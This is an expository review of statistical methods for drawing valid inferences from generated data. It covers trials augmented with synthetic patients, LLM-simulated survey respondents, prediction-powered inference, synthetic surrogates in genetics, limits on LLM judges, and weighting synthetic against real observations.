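Many clinical trials recruit too few patients to answer the question they were designed for. El Kababji, Mitsakakis and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Insufficiently Accruing Oncology Clinical Trials Using Generative Models*, argue that generated patients could rescue some of these trials. They point out that patients in an inconclusive trial took its risks for little scientific benefit.

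The researchers used ten analyses from nine completed cancer trials, mostly of breast cancer, with 50 to 7,576 patients. From each trial they removed the last 10 to 50 percent of patients recruited, trained a generator on the rest and generated replacements in all treatment groups. They made ten versions of each completed dataset, combined the results and compared the combined results with those of the original trial.

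The best generator used decision trees to generate each column from the columns before it. With up to 40 percent of the patients replaced, its estimate always fell within the original trial's confidence interval. Its conclusion had the same direction and statistical significance as the original in 88 to 100 percent of the analyses, compared with 78 to 89 percent for resampling the remaining patients. The researchers also found no sign that the treatment effect rose or fell steadily during recruitment, which supports using early patients to imitate later ones. However, the smaller trials could have detected only a large trend.

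El Kababji and colleagues also report results for the remaining real patients alone, which make the results with generated patients less impressive. Using only the remaining real patients, eight of the nine analyses that tested for an effect kept their conclusion when 20 percent of patients were missing, and seven did when half were missing. The decision-tree generator did not run on the smallest trial. Without that trial, the real patients alone agreed with the original in seven of eight analyses at both levels, which is also 88 percent.

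Agreement was easy because most of the original trials had found no significant effect. A generator that weakens the link between treatment and outcome, as CTGAN did with age and death, would usually give the same result. The clearest test was a 218-patient trial of the drug olanzapine, which had found a significant effect. The real data alone no longer showed a significant effect when half of the patients were removed. The decision-tree generator preserved the significant result when up to 40 percent were removed.

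That success may be partly due to a standard error that was too small. The researchers used the combining rule for partly generated datasets, which estimates the variance as v + b/K in the earlier notation for K datasets. The rule was designed for data in which some values of real people have been replaced, not for data in which whole people are missing. Suppose a trial planned to record 100 ages, obtained 60 and generated the other 40 from a fitted normal distribution. With ten datasets generated this way, the rule gives a variance of 1.04 on average, but the true variance is 1.71. The nominal 95 percent interval covers the true value about 87 percent of the time, or 84 percent if only 50 of the ages are real. Rubin's rule for missing data, used with proper posterior draws, would give a variance no smaller than that from the 60 real ages alone.

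El Kababji and colleagues note that generating extra patients does not increase statistical power when the data are fully generated and the analyst uses suitable combining rules. They leave open whether this also holds for a mixture of real and generated data. The calculation above shows that it does for a plain average.

Kulynych and colleagues object that this kind of validation works only for trials that succeeded. When a trial fails to recruit enough patients, there is no complete version to compare with, so nobody can tell whether the generated patients brought the estimate closer to the truth. They also argue that adding generated patients undermines the trial's protocol, because the planned tests no longer have their stated error rates.

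The case against is stronger in *Evaluating virtual-control-augmented trials for reproducing treatment effects from original RCTs* (Fernandes, Porcher and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used two stroke trials, with 19,435 and 3,035 patients, neither of which had found a significant effect on the outcome studied. They kept all the treated patients but only the first 10 or 50 percent of the control group, and filled the rest of that group with patients generated by CTGAN or TVAE.

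In the larger trial, treatment lowered the risk of death or dependency by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. When only a tenth of the controls were real and CTGAN generated the rest, the estimate was an increase of 0.4 points. When half were real, it was a reduction of 2.1 points. The naive standard error was 1.4 points in both cases. If the two groups were the same size, the actual standard error would be about 3.3 points with a tenth of the controls real and 1.7 points with half, even if the generator exactly reproduced the average of its training patients.

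To see how much the results depended on which controls the network received, the researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 randomly chosen training sets. Depending on the trial, the generator and the number of real controls, up to 64 percent of the completed trials showed a significant effect, and in up to 22 percent the confidence interval did not overlap with the original trial's. The estimated effects varied with the chance differences between the training sets.

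Some of this would happen even if the networks fit the training patients perfectly. For the larger trial with a tenth of the controls, the formulas above predict a significant result about 40 percent of the time. The rest of the 64 percent may come from errors in the networks or from the smaller trial's original result being closer to significance.

Fernandes and colleagues tested only two trials and two general-purpose networks. They note that trials are often just large enough to detect the expected effect, so a small shift can make a result significant. They also write that every trial completed from half of its controls showed a significant effect, but their figures include a reduction of 2.1 points with a standard error of 1.4, which is not significant at the usual level.

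The two studies differ in both design and conclusions. Fernandes and colleagues generated only control patients, so any error in the controls' average outcome appeared as a treatment effect. El Kababji and colleagues generated patients in every group, so an error shared by all the groups would cancel out. They also found that the deep networks did worse than the decision trees.

### Generated participants and survey answers

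Language models contain information from outside the trial, so a generator based on one might do better than a network trained only on the trial. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested this with two field experiments that encouraged people in Ghana and Sweden to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They gave GPT-4o and four open-weight models a description of each participant and their treatment, and asked for the probability of vaccination. They also fine-tuned the open-weight models on a pilot sample of 20 percent of each trial's participants, and compared the predictions with a separate 60 percent.

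Without the pilot data, some models put the vaccination rate of a group as much as 75 percentage points from the true figure. Fine-tuning on the pilot made the rates much more realistic, but the estimated treatment effects then followed the pilot's chance results. A payment in Sweden raised vaccination by 1.6 points in the pilot and 4.7 points in the held-out sample. The models tuned only on the pilot estimated between 1.6 and 2.8 points. Generating a million participants would make such an estimate very precise but would not move it towards 4.7.

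As in the cancer trials, the benchmark was noisy, so estimates could easily agree with it. Every effect from a model tuned on the pilot fell within its 95 percent prediction interval. But across the five Swedish treatments, the models tuned on the pilot alone had a typical error of 2.3 to 3.0 points, while predicting no effect for every treatment gave an error of 2.3 points. Batistoni and colleagues conclude that, in trials of this size, a close match to the benchmark does not show whether a model has learned anything about the effects.

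Generated survey answers can produce the same false certainty. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, examined answers from a GPT model that imitated respondents to a long-running United States election survey. Respondents rated groups and political parties from 0 (very cold feelings) to 100 (very warm). Intervals that treated the generated ratings as real were too narrow and missed the true averages. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) also reports large biases in regression estimates based only on generated data, in tasks that included classifying text by politeness and stance.

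Tan and Zrnic explain that if the model's value is at most Δ from the truth, the analyst can get a valid interval by extending the naive one by Δ on both sides. They also describe earlier work by other researchers that limits the number of generated answers so that the generation noise keeps the interval wide enough to cover the model's error. In the wrong-width example, Δ is 0.016 once the fitted mean is accurate, so the extended interval is at least 0.032 wide however many observations the analyst generates. The analyst can't learn the size of Δ from the generated data and has to use real data instead.

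## Using real data to correct for a wrong model

An analyst who has some real data can correct for a wrong model without knowing Δ, the model's distance from the truth. The real observations determine where the estimate is centred, and the model's output only reduces the scatter around that value. If the model is bad, the estimate gains little precision but is not biased.

### Prediction-powered inference

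Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 10,100 patients but knows the ages of only 100 of them, a random sample. A network from another hospital predicts age from an X-ray. For the 100 patients, the true ages average 51 and the predictions average 56, so the predictions seem about 5 years too high. The predictions for the other 10,000 patients average 54.5. Subtracting 5 years gives an estimated average age of 49.5.

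Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the formula for an average. Write y for a real label (here, an age) and f for the model's prediction. With n labelled records and U unlabelled ones, the estimate is

(1/U) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i),

where the first sum runs over the unlabelled records and the second over the labelled ones. The first term estimates the average prediction in the population, which may be far from the average label. The second term estimates the difference between the two. On average, the terms add up to E(f) + E(y) − E(f) = E(y), so the predictions cancel however wrong they are.

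The cancellation requires the labelled and unlabelled records to be random samples from the same population. The labelled records must also be absent from the model's training data. If the network had trained on the 100 known ages, its errors on them would be unusually small, so the correction would be too small.

If σ is the standard deviation of the labels, σ_f that of the predictions and ρ the correlation between them, the variance of the estimate is

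σ_f²/U + (σ² + σ_f² − 2ρσσ_f)/n.

The average of the real labels alone has variance σ²/n. Using the predictions therefore makes the estimate worse whenever

ρ < ½(σ_f/σ)(1 + n/U).

If labels and predictions have the same variance and the number of unlabelled records, U, is very large, the correlation between labels and predictions has to exceed 0.5 for the predictions to help. If there are only as many unlabelled records as labelled ones, no correlation below 1 is high enough.

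Multiplying every prediction by a weight λ solves this. The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, and the best choice is λ = ρσ/(σ_f(1 + n/U)), which gives the variance

(σ²/n)(1 − ρ²U/(n + U)).

This is never above σ²/n, because the weight falls to zero when the predictions carry no information. In practice the analyst has to estimate the weight from the data, so the guarantee is only approximate in small samples.

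The table applies both formulas to 100 known ages, with a standard deviation of 10 years for both ages and predictions. The known ages alone give a standard error of 1 year.

| Correlation ρ | Unlabelled records U | Standard error, unweighted | Standard error, best weight | Known ages that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10,000 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 110 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 1.26 | 0.87 | 132 |
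| 0.7 | 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 194 |
| 0.95 | 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 940 |

With unlimited unlabelled records, each real label counts for G = 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where G is the amplification factor for the labelled data. G is about 2 at a correlation of ρ = 0.7 and reaches 10 only at about ρ = 0.95.

The gain comes from the unlabelled X-rays, which are real observations. They describe the hospital's patients more precisely than 100 X-rays can, and the network's predictions turn that into information about age. Generated X-rays cannot replace them. Suppose the hospital trains a generator on the 100 labelled X-rays and produces 10,000 more. If the generator is accurate enough to reproduce the average prediction of 56, the corrected estimate is 56 − 5 = 51, which is just the average of the known ages. If the generated X-rays give a different average prediction, the difference is added to the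 estimate as error.

### Synthetic surrogates in genetic studies

The same idea works for regression coefficients. Geneticists use biobanks to test millions of genetic variants for an association with a trait. These biobanks hold genetic data on hundreds of thousands of people but have often measured the trait in only some of them. A common remedy is to predict the missing values and then analyse all the values as if they had been measured.

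Zachary McCaw and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2024, synthetic surrogates or SynSurr. They predict the trait for everyone, including the people with measurements, and treat the prediction as a second outcome that they analyse jointly with the first. Let β̂ be a variant's estimated effect on the measured trait, γ̂_n its effect on the prediction among the same n people, and γ̂_all its effect on the prediction among all n + U people. In large samples, the joint analysis amounts to the estimate

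β̂ − λ(γ̂_n − γ̂_all).

The two γ̂ terms estimate the same quantity, so their difference averages to zero even if the variant affects the prediction differently from the trait. With the best λ, the variance is again multiplied by 1 − ρ²U/(n + U), where ρ is now the correlation that remains after accounting for the other variables in the regression. The method assumes that whether a measurement is missing does not depend on its value, once the analysis accounts for the observed variables.

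Pooling measured and predicted values can produce false discoveries. Suppose 10,000 people have measurements and 90,000 have predictions. Half carry a variant that raises body weight but does not affect the trait. If the model uses body weight, it might predict values 0.05 standard deviations higher for carriers. The pooled analysis then finds a difference of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, which is at least seven standard errors and passes the usual threshold for genetic studies. In the SynSurr estimate, γ̂_n and γ̂_all both centre on 0.05, so the bias cancels. Abdel-Azim and colleagues, whose review shares an author with SynSurr, warn of this kind of bias whenever analysts treat synthetic values as observed.

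*Deep learning-based phenotype imputation on population-scale biobank data increases genetic discoveries* shows how accurate such predictions can be. In simulations, the squared correlation between predicted and true values was 0.51 for lifetime depression (missing for 80 percent of people in the UK Biobank), 0.31 for cannabis use (67 percent) and 0.51 for the blood marker direct bilirubin (21 percent). By the formula above, a SynSurr analysis with these predictions would make each real measurement count for about 1.7, 1.3 and 1.1 measurements. The study instead analysed the predicted values as traits, choosing traits for which large independent genetic studies were available to check the findings. Such a check also protects against errors in the predictions, but not every trait has an independent study.

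### How many labels a judge can save

Developers of language models often use one model as a judge to grade another's answers, because human labels are expensive. Treating the judge's grades as correct can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 true-or-false questions, and two better models get those 80 right and some of the others too. On the other 20 questions, the judge marks their correct answers wrong and their wrong answers right. A model with 90 correct answers therefore scores 90, while a model with 95 scores 85.

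Real judges' errors are less extreme. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79 percent of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, to rank the ten best models on that test in July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly out of order. A simulated judge that was right only 60 percent of the time but made its errors at random preserved the order almost perfectly.

Prediction-powered inference removes the bias with a small set of human labels, but Dorner and colleagues proved that it cannot save many labels when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and G at most 2. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge rejects all ten mistakes but also ten correct answers. The judge is right 90 percent of the time, but only half of its rejections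 are justified. Here ρ² is 0.44 and G is 1.8. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 90 percent of the time and would save no labels. In the true-or-false example, where the better models share every correct answer with the judge, G cannot exceed 1.125.

A different unbiased correction formula cannot get around this limit if each answer is scored as either right or wrong, the labelled cases are a random sample, and the analyst ignores the content of the questions. Dorner and colleagues proved that under these conditions the optimally weighted estimate has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate.

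In their tests on MMLU, G exceeded 2 only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often far lower. When GPT-4 judged conversations on the MT-Bench benchmark, G came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. With these probabilities and Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, G rose slightly above 2 for a model that was 5 percentage points less accurate, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

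The models in these tests are old, but the limit depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades. A judge that makes a fraction ε as many errors as the model can raise G to at most 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth of the errors could in principle make each label count as 20. A judge can be that much more accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model grades a weaker one.

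Later work mostly changes which cases are labeled or what is assumed about the judge. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) considers whether an updated model is worse than the old one. Cases where the two versions give the same answer cannot affect the difference in accuracy, so only the cases where they disagree need labels. If they disagree on 5 percent of cases, this takes about a twentieth of the labels that a random sample would need. A judge can be used to choose which disagreements to label first. As long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of being selected, a bad judge wastes labels but does not invalidate the result.

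*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. The proof of the factor of 2 does not allow for outside information such as reliable limits on these rates. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates may differ between evaluated models, which makes comparisons between models more fragile than a single model's score. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that, for finding the best few items in a list, correcting a cheap judge usually costs less than paying for a leading one, although the leading judge found every top item for about 42 cents.

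### Generated records linked to real ones

An analyst can use wholly generated records in a similar way if each one is linked to a real record. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* creates this link by giving a language model one real text at a time and asking it for a new text of the same kind. The model then labels both texts. A researcher studying whether hedging words make requests seem more polite might have a few human-labelled requests and a large unlabelled collection. Each real request would then have two sets of machine labels, its own and those of its generated partner.

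The estimator uses the generalised method of moments, which chooses parameter values that bring a set of averages as close to zero as possible. The effect of interest appears only in averages over the human-labelled texts, so these alone determine the value on which the estimate centres. The method also estimates the effect using each set of machine labels instead of the human labels, once from the human-labelled texts and once from the whole collection. If the machine labels give a higher effect in the human-labelled texts than in the whole collection, the human labels in that sample probably give too high an effect as well, so the method lowers the estimate. For a simple average with one set of machine labels, this gives the same result in large samples as prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

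In large samples, the estimate is guaranteed to be at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. If the errors in the machine labels are unrelated to those in the human labels, the method gives the machine labels no weight. Texts generated without a link to particular real ones therefore could not improve the estimate, because their errors would be unrelated to those in the real sample.

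The experiments comprised eight regression tasks on politeness, news headlines about climate change and bills in the United States Congress. GPT-4o generated and labelled the texts, and the researchers repeated each experiment 200 times. The estimator had the lowest mean squared error on all eight tasks and the narrowest confidence intervals on seven. With very few human labels, it cut the mean squared error by more than half. Adding the generated texts consistently improved on using machine labels for the real texts alone. A plausible explanation is that each generated text acts as a second, noisy reading of the real text it is paired with, so the information still comes from the unlabelled collection. The guarantee holds only for large samples, and the researchers caution that intervals may be too narrow when human labels are extremely scarce.

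### Limiting the damage from unlinked data

When generated records have no such link, an analyst can still add them to the real data and limit the harm they can do. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, do this by running an ordinary statistical method three times. For a hypothesis test with an intended false-positive rate of 5 percent and an extra allowance of 2 percent, the runs are:

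- the test on the real data at 5 percent
- the test on the real data at 7 percent
- the test on the real and generated data together at 5 percent

The procedure rejects the hypothesis if the 5 percent test on the real data does, or if both of the other tests do. It therefore rejects only if the 7 percent test on the real data does, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below 7 percent however bad the generated data are. The closer the generated data are to the real distribution, the closer the guaranteed rate is to 5 percent. The procedure requires only that the ordinary method works on real data at both levels. Bashari and colleagues prove that generated data can't bring any benefit unless the procedure allows a false-positive rate above 5 percent.

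The same rule limits the gain. Suppose the true mean age is 52 and an analyst tests whether it is above 50 using 100 real ages. The test detects the difference 64 percent of the time at the 5 percent level and 70 percent at the 7 percent level. Even with unlimited perfect generated data, the combined procedure can detect it at most 70 percent of the time, the same as the 7 percent test alone. But when the generated data are good, the combined procedure keeps the false-positive rate closer to 5 percent.

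The main experiment used AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The goal was to withhold unreliable parts of each prediction so that accepted parts with an error above 3 ångströms made up, on average, at most 5 percent of a protein. Bashari and colleagues had 10 proteins with known structures and 1,000 synthetic examples made from related protein sequences and AlphaFold's predictions. For one difficult protein, the standard method withheld the entire structure. With an extra allowance of 5 percent, the combined procedure withheld 85.6 percent, and the accepted parts with large errors made up about 7 percent of the protein.

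Much of this improvement came from the standard method's allowance for the next protein being entirely wrong. With ten proteins, this allowance alone adds 1/11, or about 9 percent, to the error estimate, so the method cannot meet a 5 percent limit without withholding every prediction. At a 10 percent limit, it can accept some predictions even without synthetic data.

An experiment with images shows the value of the guardrail. The task was to give each photograph a set of possible labels that contained the correct one 95 percent of the time. Generated pictures of Siberian huskies looked convincing, but a method that relied on them alone included the correct label for only 60 percent of real huskies. The procedure that combines real and generated images guarantees at least 93 percent coverage on average. For magpies, the generated images were good, and the combined procedure's coverage stayed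 close to 95 percent. The relaxed method using only real images fell as low as 60 percent for some samples.

Bashari and colleagues suggest setting the allowance to a fraction of the intended error rate, such as a fifth or a half, depending on how much extra error the analyst can accept if the generated data are poor.

### Learning the model's error from past tasks

An analyst may have no real data at all for the current question, but have both real and generated data for similar earlier ones. Tan and Zrnic use these earlier tasks to estimate how far the model is likely to be from the truth this time. Their method has three steps:

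1. Generate data for the new task and compute an ordinary confidence interval for the model's value.
2. For each past task, compute a confidence interval for the real value minus the model's value.
3. Sort the lower ends of the past intervals and the upper ends separately, discard the most extreme ones and add the resulting range to the interval from step 1.

If the model's values were consistently too high in the past, step 3 moves the new interval down as well as widening it.

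The method assumes task exchangeability, meaning that the new task could equally well have been any of the past ones. The new task's difference from the model is then equally likely to take any rank among the past differences. Each step has its own permitted error rate, and the probability that the final interval misses the truth is at most the sum of these three rates. Even if step 3 were allowed the full 5 percent error rate of a 95 percent interval, it would need at least 39 past tasks to produce a finite range. If the tasks are only roughly exchangeable, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much they differ.

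| Quantity | Tasks tested | Intended coverage | Naive coverage | Coverage with past tasks | Typical interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of social groups, 0 to 100 | 33 | 85% | 3% | 97% | 30 points |
| Presidential approval, two parties | 48 | 80% | 0% | 100% | 44 and 20 percentage points |
| Win rates of chatbots | 73 | 90% | 19% | 100% | 6.7 percentage points |

For the election survey, GPT-3.5 produced the ratings, and the 2016 survey supplied the past tasks for 2020. The approval ratings come from twelve Pew surveys in four regions, and GPT-4o imitated the respondents. The chatbot study compared about 281,000 human votes with an automatic rater's predictions.

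The intervals are valid but sometimes too wide to be useful. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a survey of six real people would give an 85 percent interval about as narrow as the 30-point one in the first row. The chatbot intervals are much more informative, about as narrow as those from 600 human votes. The automatic rater's errors were apparently similar across chatbots, so past errors predicted new ones well.

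The high coverage is also weaker evidence than the number of tasks suggests, because all 33 ratings depend on a single comparison between two survey years. A change in the model's accuracy between those years could affect many ratings at once. In the approval study, Tan and Zrnic predicted each region using other regions from the same survey. They also ran a stricter test that used only the ten earliest surveys to predict the last two, and all eight intervals contained the true values. They stress that the guarantee is for a randomly chosen task. Coverage can be much lower for a question on a subject the model handles unusually badly.

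If the analyst has a few real observations for the new task, a simple option is to compute one interval from them and another from the past tasks, and keep the overlap. The error rates of the two intervals add up, so each needs a lower error rate than it would on its own.

### Correcting the generator before release

All these methods leave the generator unchanged and require the analyst to have some real data. A hospital that releases only generated records can instead correct them first. Decruyenaere and colleagues do this without retraining the generator, by removing the difference between the value of a chosen statistic under the generator and its value in the real data.

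To correct an average, the hospital generates a very large sample, such as a million patients, and compares its average age with that of the real patients. If the generated patients are 2 years too old on average, it subtracts 2 years from every generated age. To correct a regression coefficient, it adjusts the generated outcomes to remove the network's error in the effect. Suppose half of similar patients receive a therapy that lowers blood pressure by 5 units in the real data but only 3 in the generated data. In the generated data, the hospital then subtracts 1 unit from each treated patient's blood pressure and adds 1 to each untreated patient's.

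After the correction, an average has the same variance as under the simple normal model if the network's remaining errors shrink fast enough. An outside analyst who knows n can then get a valid interval by using the factor √(1 + N/n).

In the simulations with CTGAN and TVAE, this largely fixed the slow shrinking of errors. The table shows the exponent a, which should be 0.5, from fitting the curve n^(−a) to the standard error.

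| Estimate | Network | a, before correction | a, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | CTGAN | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Average age | TVAE | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Effect of therapy | CTGAN | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Effect of therapy | TVAE | 0.09 | 0.46 |

Intervals for the average age then had close to 95 percent coverage at every sample size. Intervals for the effect of therapy did too with TVAE, but they remained too narrow with CTGAN. Decruyenaere and colleagues attribute the narrow intervals to using the same patients to train the network and to correct it.

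They also treated 19,285 patients from a large stroke trial as a complete population and repeatedly drew samples of 500. The true difference in the risk of death between patients with and without aspirin was 0.9 percentage points. Of the first 15 intervals from uncorrected generated data, 7 did not contain the true difference, even though the standard errors already allowed for the size of the real sample. After the correction, all 15 contained it.

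The correction makes generated data as informative as the real data for the chosen statistic, but no more. In a test with census records, a million corrected observations gave intervals about as wide as those from the original sample. The correction would also remove a genuine gain. In the interval example, a fitted normal distribution had a G of 70. The correction would replace the model's probability with the share of real observations in the interval, and G would fall to 1.

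The hospital also has to know in advance which statistics people will want. Correcting the average age doesn't correct the relationship between age and death. Decruyenaere and colleagues leave correcting several statistics at once to future work.

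## Pooling generated data with real data

An analyst who has real data can also combine it with generated data and analyse the two as one dataset. Unlike the bias-corrected methods, pooling carries the generator's errors into the estimate, so it can make the estimate worse as well as better.

### The pooled average

In the example of the patients' ages, a researcher fits a normal distribution to n real ages and draws N more from it. If A is the real average, the generated average is A + e, where the noise e has variance σ²/N. The average of all n + N ages is then A + eN/(n + N), and its variance is

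σ²[1/n + N/(n + N)²].

The second term is the extra error from pooling. It is largest when N equals n, and there it raises the variance by 25 percent. With 100 real and 100 generated ages, the standard error rises from 1 year to 1.12 years. With either 10 or 1,000 generated ages, it is 1.04 years, because ten ages carry little weight and the average of a thousand is close to A. The naive formula for 200 ages gives a standard error of 0.71 years, so a nominal 95 percent interval covers the true mean only 78 percent of the time.

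Pooling can help when the generator adds something the usual analysis lacks. A pretrained generator may contain information from outside the real dataset. Generated rows can stabilize an unstable method such as a decision tree, much as averaging over datasets does. If a group has very few real members, a generator can fill in patterns learned from everyone else.

### The best weight

A pooled average lies between the average of the real data and the average of the generated data, so adding generated data pulls the estimate towards the generated average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Adding more generated rows increases the pull, whether or not the generator is accurate.

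Suppose the real estimate is unbiased with variance v. The generator's answer has bias b and variance u, and its errors are independent of those in the real data. If the generator's answer gets weight w and the real estimate gets 1 − w, the mean squared error is

(1 − w)²v + w²(b² + u).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight,

w = v/(v + b² + u).

For example, a hospital has 100 real ages, so v is 1. It borrows a generator that another hospital fitted to 2,500 of its patients, who are on average 1.5 years older. The squared bias is 2.25. The generator's variance is 0.04 from its training data, plus 0.01 if the hospital generates 10,000 ages. These add up to 2.30, so the best weight for the generated data is 1/3.30, or 0.30.

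| Data used | Weight on the generator | Typical error, years | Real ages that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real ages | 0 | 1.00 | 100 |
| With 28 generated, all counted equally | 0.22 | 0.94 | 112 |
| With 100 generated, all counted equally | 0.50 | 1.04 | 93 |
| With 10,000 generated, all counted equally | 0.99 | 1.50 | 44 |
| With 10,000 generated, best weight | 0.30 | 0.83 | 143 |

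On their own, the 10,000 generated ages give an estimate as accurate as one from σ²/(b² + u), or about 43, real ages. Pooling them in the best way with the 100 real ages gives an estimate as accurate as one from about 143 real ages. When the errors are independent, an analyst should therefore count a generated dataset as the equivalent number of real observations, however many rows it has.

When a generator is fitted to the analyst's own data, the estimate from generated data shares some of the error in the estimate from real data. If c is the covariance between the two errors, the best weight for the generated data becomes (v − c)/(v + b² + u − 2c). For the mean of a fitted normal distribution, c equals v, so the best weight is zero. But in the earlier example of a normal distribution with the wrong width, the errors are almost uncorrelated. With 1,000 real observations, the generated data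 alone had a G of 0.55, yet a pool that gives them a weight of 0.35 is as accurate as about 1,500 real observations.

### Choosing the weight without knowing the bias

The analyst rarely knows b. For a single average, no rule that chooses the weight from the data can beat the real average whatever the truth is. Charles Stein's classic result is that such a rule exists for three or more averages at once. If d averages A_j each have variance v and the generator's answers are F_j, the rule gives the generator the weight

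(d − 2)v/Σ(A_j − F_j)².

The rule gives the generator less weight when it is further from the real data. With ten averages like the one above, the rule gives a mean squared error of about 0.78 per average, compared with 0.70 for the best weight and 1 for the real data alone. The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate of a particular average can get worse.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, connect pooling to Stein's result and extend the weighting rule to machine learning. They multiply the training loss on the real data by 1 − w and the loss on the other data by w. They propose that the error above the lowest achievable level is approximately

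w²B + [w²S^(1/β) + (1 − w)²R^(1/β)]^β.

R is the excess error from training on the real data alone. B is the excess error from training on an unlimited amount of the other data, and S is the additional error from having only a finite amount of it. The exponent β describes how fast errors fall with sample size. When β is 1, the formula reduces to the one for the average. A developer can estimate all these quantities by training on each source separately, then choose the weight and the amount of extra data before training on the mixture.

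The formula predicted the test error well for most of the mixtures tested. These combined film reviews with book reviews or reviews from another site, one set of labelled images with another, and gene data from 3,580 women with cancer with data from 3,640 men. Weighting every observation equally could increase the error as more extra data was added, while the best weighted mixture kept improving. In a simulated regression with 500 coefficients and 1,000 real observations, extra data helped even when its true coefficients were unrelated to those of the real data. Least squares estimates are so noisy in that setting that pulling them towards almost any fixed point reduces the error.

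These results apply only indirectly to generative models. The extra data came from other real datasets or separate simulations, and the theory assumes that they are independent of the real sample. Data from a generator fitted to that sample violate this assumption. Jain and colleagues recommend choosing the weight that gives the lowest error on held-out real data, which also works for such a generator if it was not trained on the held-out data.

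### Catalytic priors

In 2020, Dongming Huang, Nathan Stein, Donald Rubin and Samuel Kou developed the *catalytic prior*, a Bayesian prior built from weighted generated data for models with too many parameters for the available data. The analyst fits a simpler model, generates M observations from it, and then fits the complicated model to the real and generated data together. Each generated observation counts as τ/M of a real one, so together they count as τ observations (*Catalytic Priors*, 2022). A larger M reduces the noise from generating the data without increasing the simpler model's influence.

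For an average, the estimate is (nA + τF)/(n + τ), where F is the simpler model's estimate. In the hospital example, the best τ would be about 43, whether the hospital generated a thousand ages or a million.

In a regression, the simpler model might assume that none of the inputs affects the outcome. Suppose 100 real observations give a slope of 5 and τ is 10. Adding many generated observations shrinks the slope to 5 × 100/110, or about 4.5. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) notes that in linear regression the method amounts to ridge regression, except that it shrinks the coefficients towards the simpler model's estimates instead of zero. *Bayesian inference on Cox regression models using catalytic prior distributions* (2023) applies the same idea to survival times.

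The simpler model learns from the same real data, so *Synthetic Priors* does not count the generated observations as outside information. Any gain comes from the simpler model's stronger assumption. If that assumption is badly wrong, a fixed τ limits the resulting error as n grows.

### How much to generate

When every row counts equally, the amount of generated data also sets the weight. Let B now stand for the generator's squared bias plus the variance it inherits from its own training data, 2.29 in the hospital example. For independent errors, the mean squared error of the pooled average is

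v(1 − w) + Bw², with w = N/(n + N).

The first term is the noise in all n + N values, and the second is the model error. If B is less than half of v, the error keeps falling as N grows and then levels off. Otherwise, it falls to a minimum at w = v/(2B) and then rises. For the hospital, the error is lowest with 28 generated ages, and with more than 77 the pooled estimate is worse than the estimate from the real data alone.

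Shen, Liu and Shen (2023), in *Boosting Data Analytics with Synthetic Volume Expansion*, describe similar curves for methods that train on generated data only. They call the best amount the "reflection point". Their bound on the error with N generated observations is

(error with N real observations) + 2UN·TV,

where U is the largest possible loss and TV is the total variation distance between the fitted and true distributions. If the first term is C/N^α, the bound is smallest when N = (αC/(2U·TV))^(1/(1 + α)).

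The bound is much too pessimistic to guide practice. Its second term grows without limit, whereas the error of an average levels off at the fitted model's error. When α is 1, the bound guarantees an improvement over n real observations only if the model's distance from the truth is of order 1/n², or about a millionth for n = 1,000. Even a normal distribution of known width fitted to 1,000 observations is typically about 0.01 from the truth. Another theorem proves that the best N is finite, but it assumes that the excess error grows at least in proportion to N up to some point and never again falls below the level reached there.

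For each of eight datasets, Shen and colleagues trained a diffusion model on one part of the data, fine-tuned it on a second part and generated up to 30 times as many rows as the second part contained. They then trained CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on the generated rows. This lowered the error by 0.6 to 17.4 percent in classification and 0.03 to 12.3 percent in regression, compared with training CatBoost on the second part alone. The best amount of generated data was usually at least five times the real data. Beyond the best amount, the error rose on some datasets and levelled off on others.

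The generator was trained on the first part of each dataset, but the CatBoost model in the comparison was not. A neural network that used both parts did better than the generated data on two of the eight datasets. The study did not train CatBoost directly on both parts, so it does not show whether generating data was better than using the original data. In another test, the generator was trained on data from 32,650 men and then adapted to data from 1,350 women. For predicting women's incomes, the best amount of generated data was 23 times the size of the female sample. It lowered the error rate by about 5 percent relative to CatBoost trained on the women's data alone.

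*When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) separates two changes that can be confused in such comparisons. A developer can write more exam questions from the same set of originals, which increases N in the notation used here, or expand the set of originals, which increases n.

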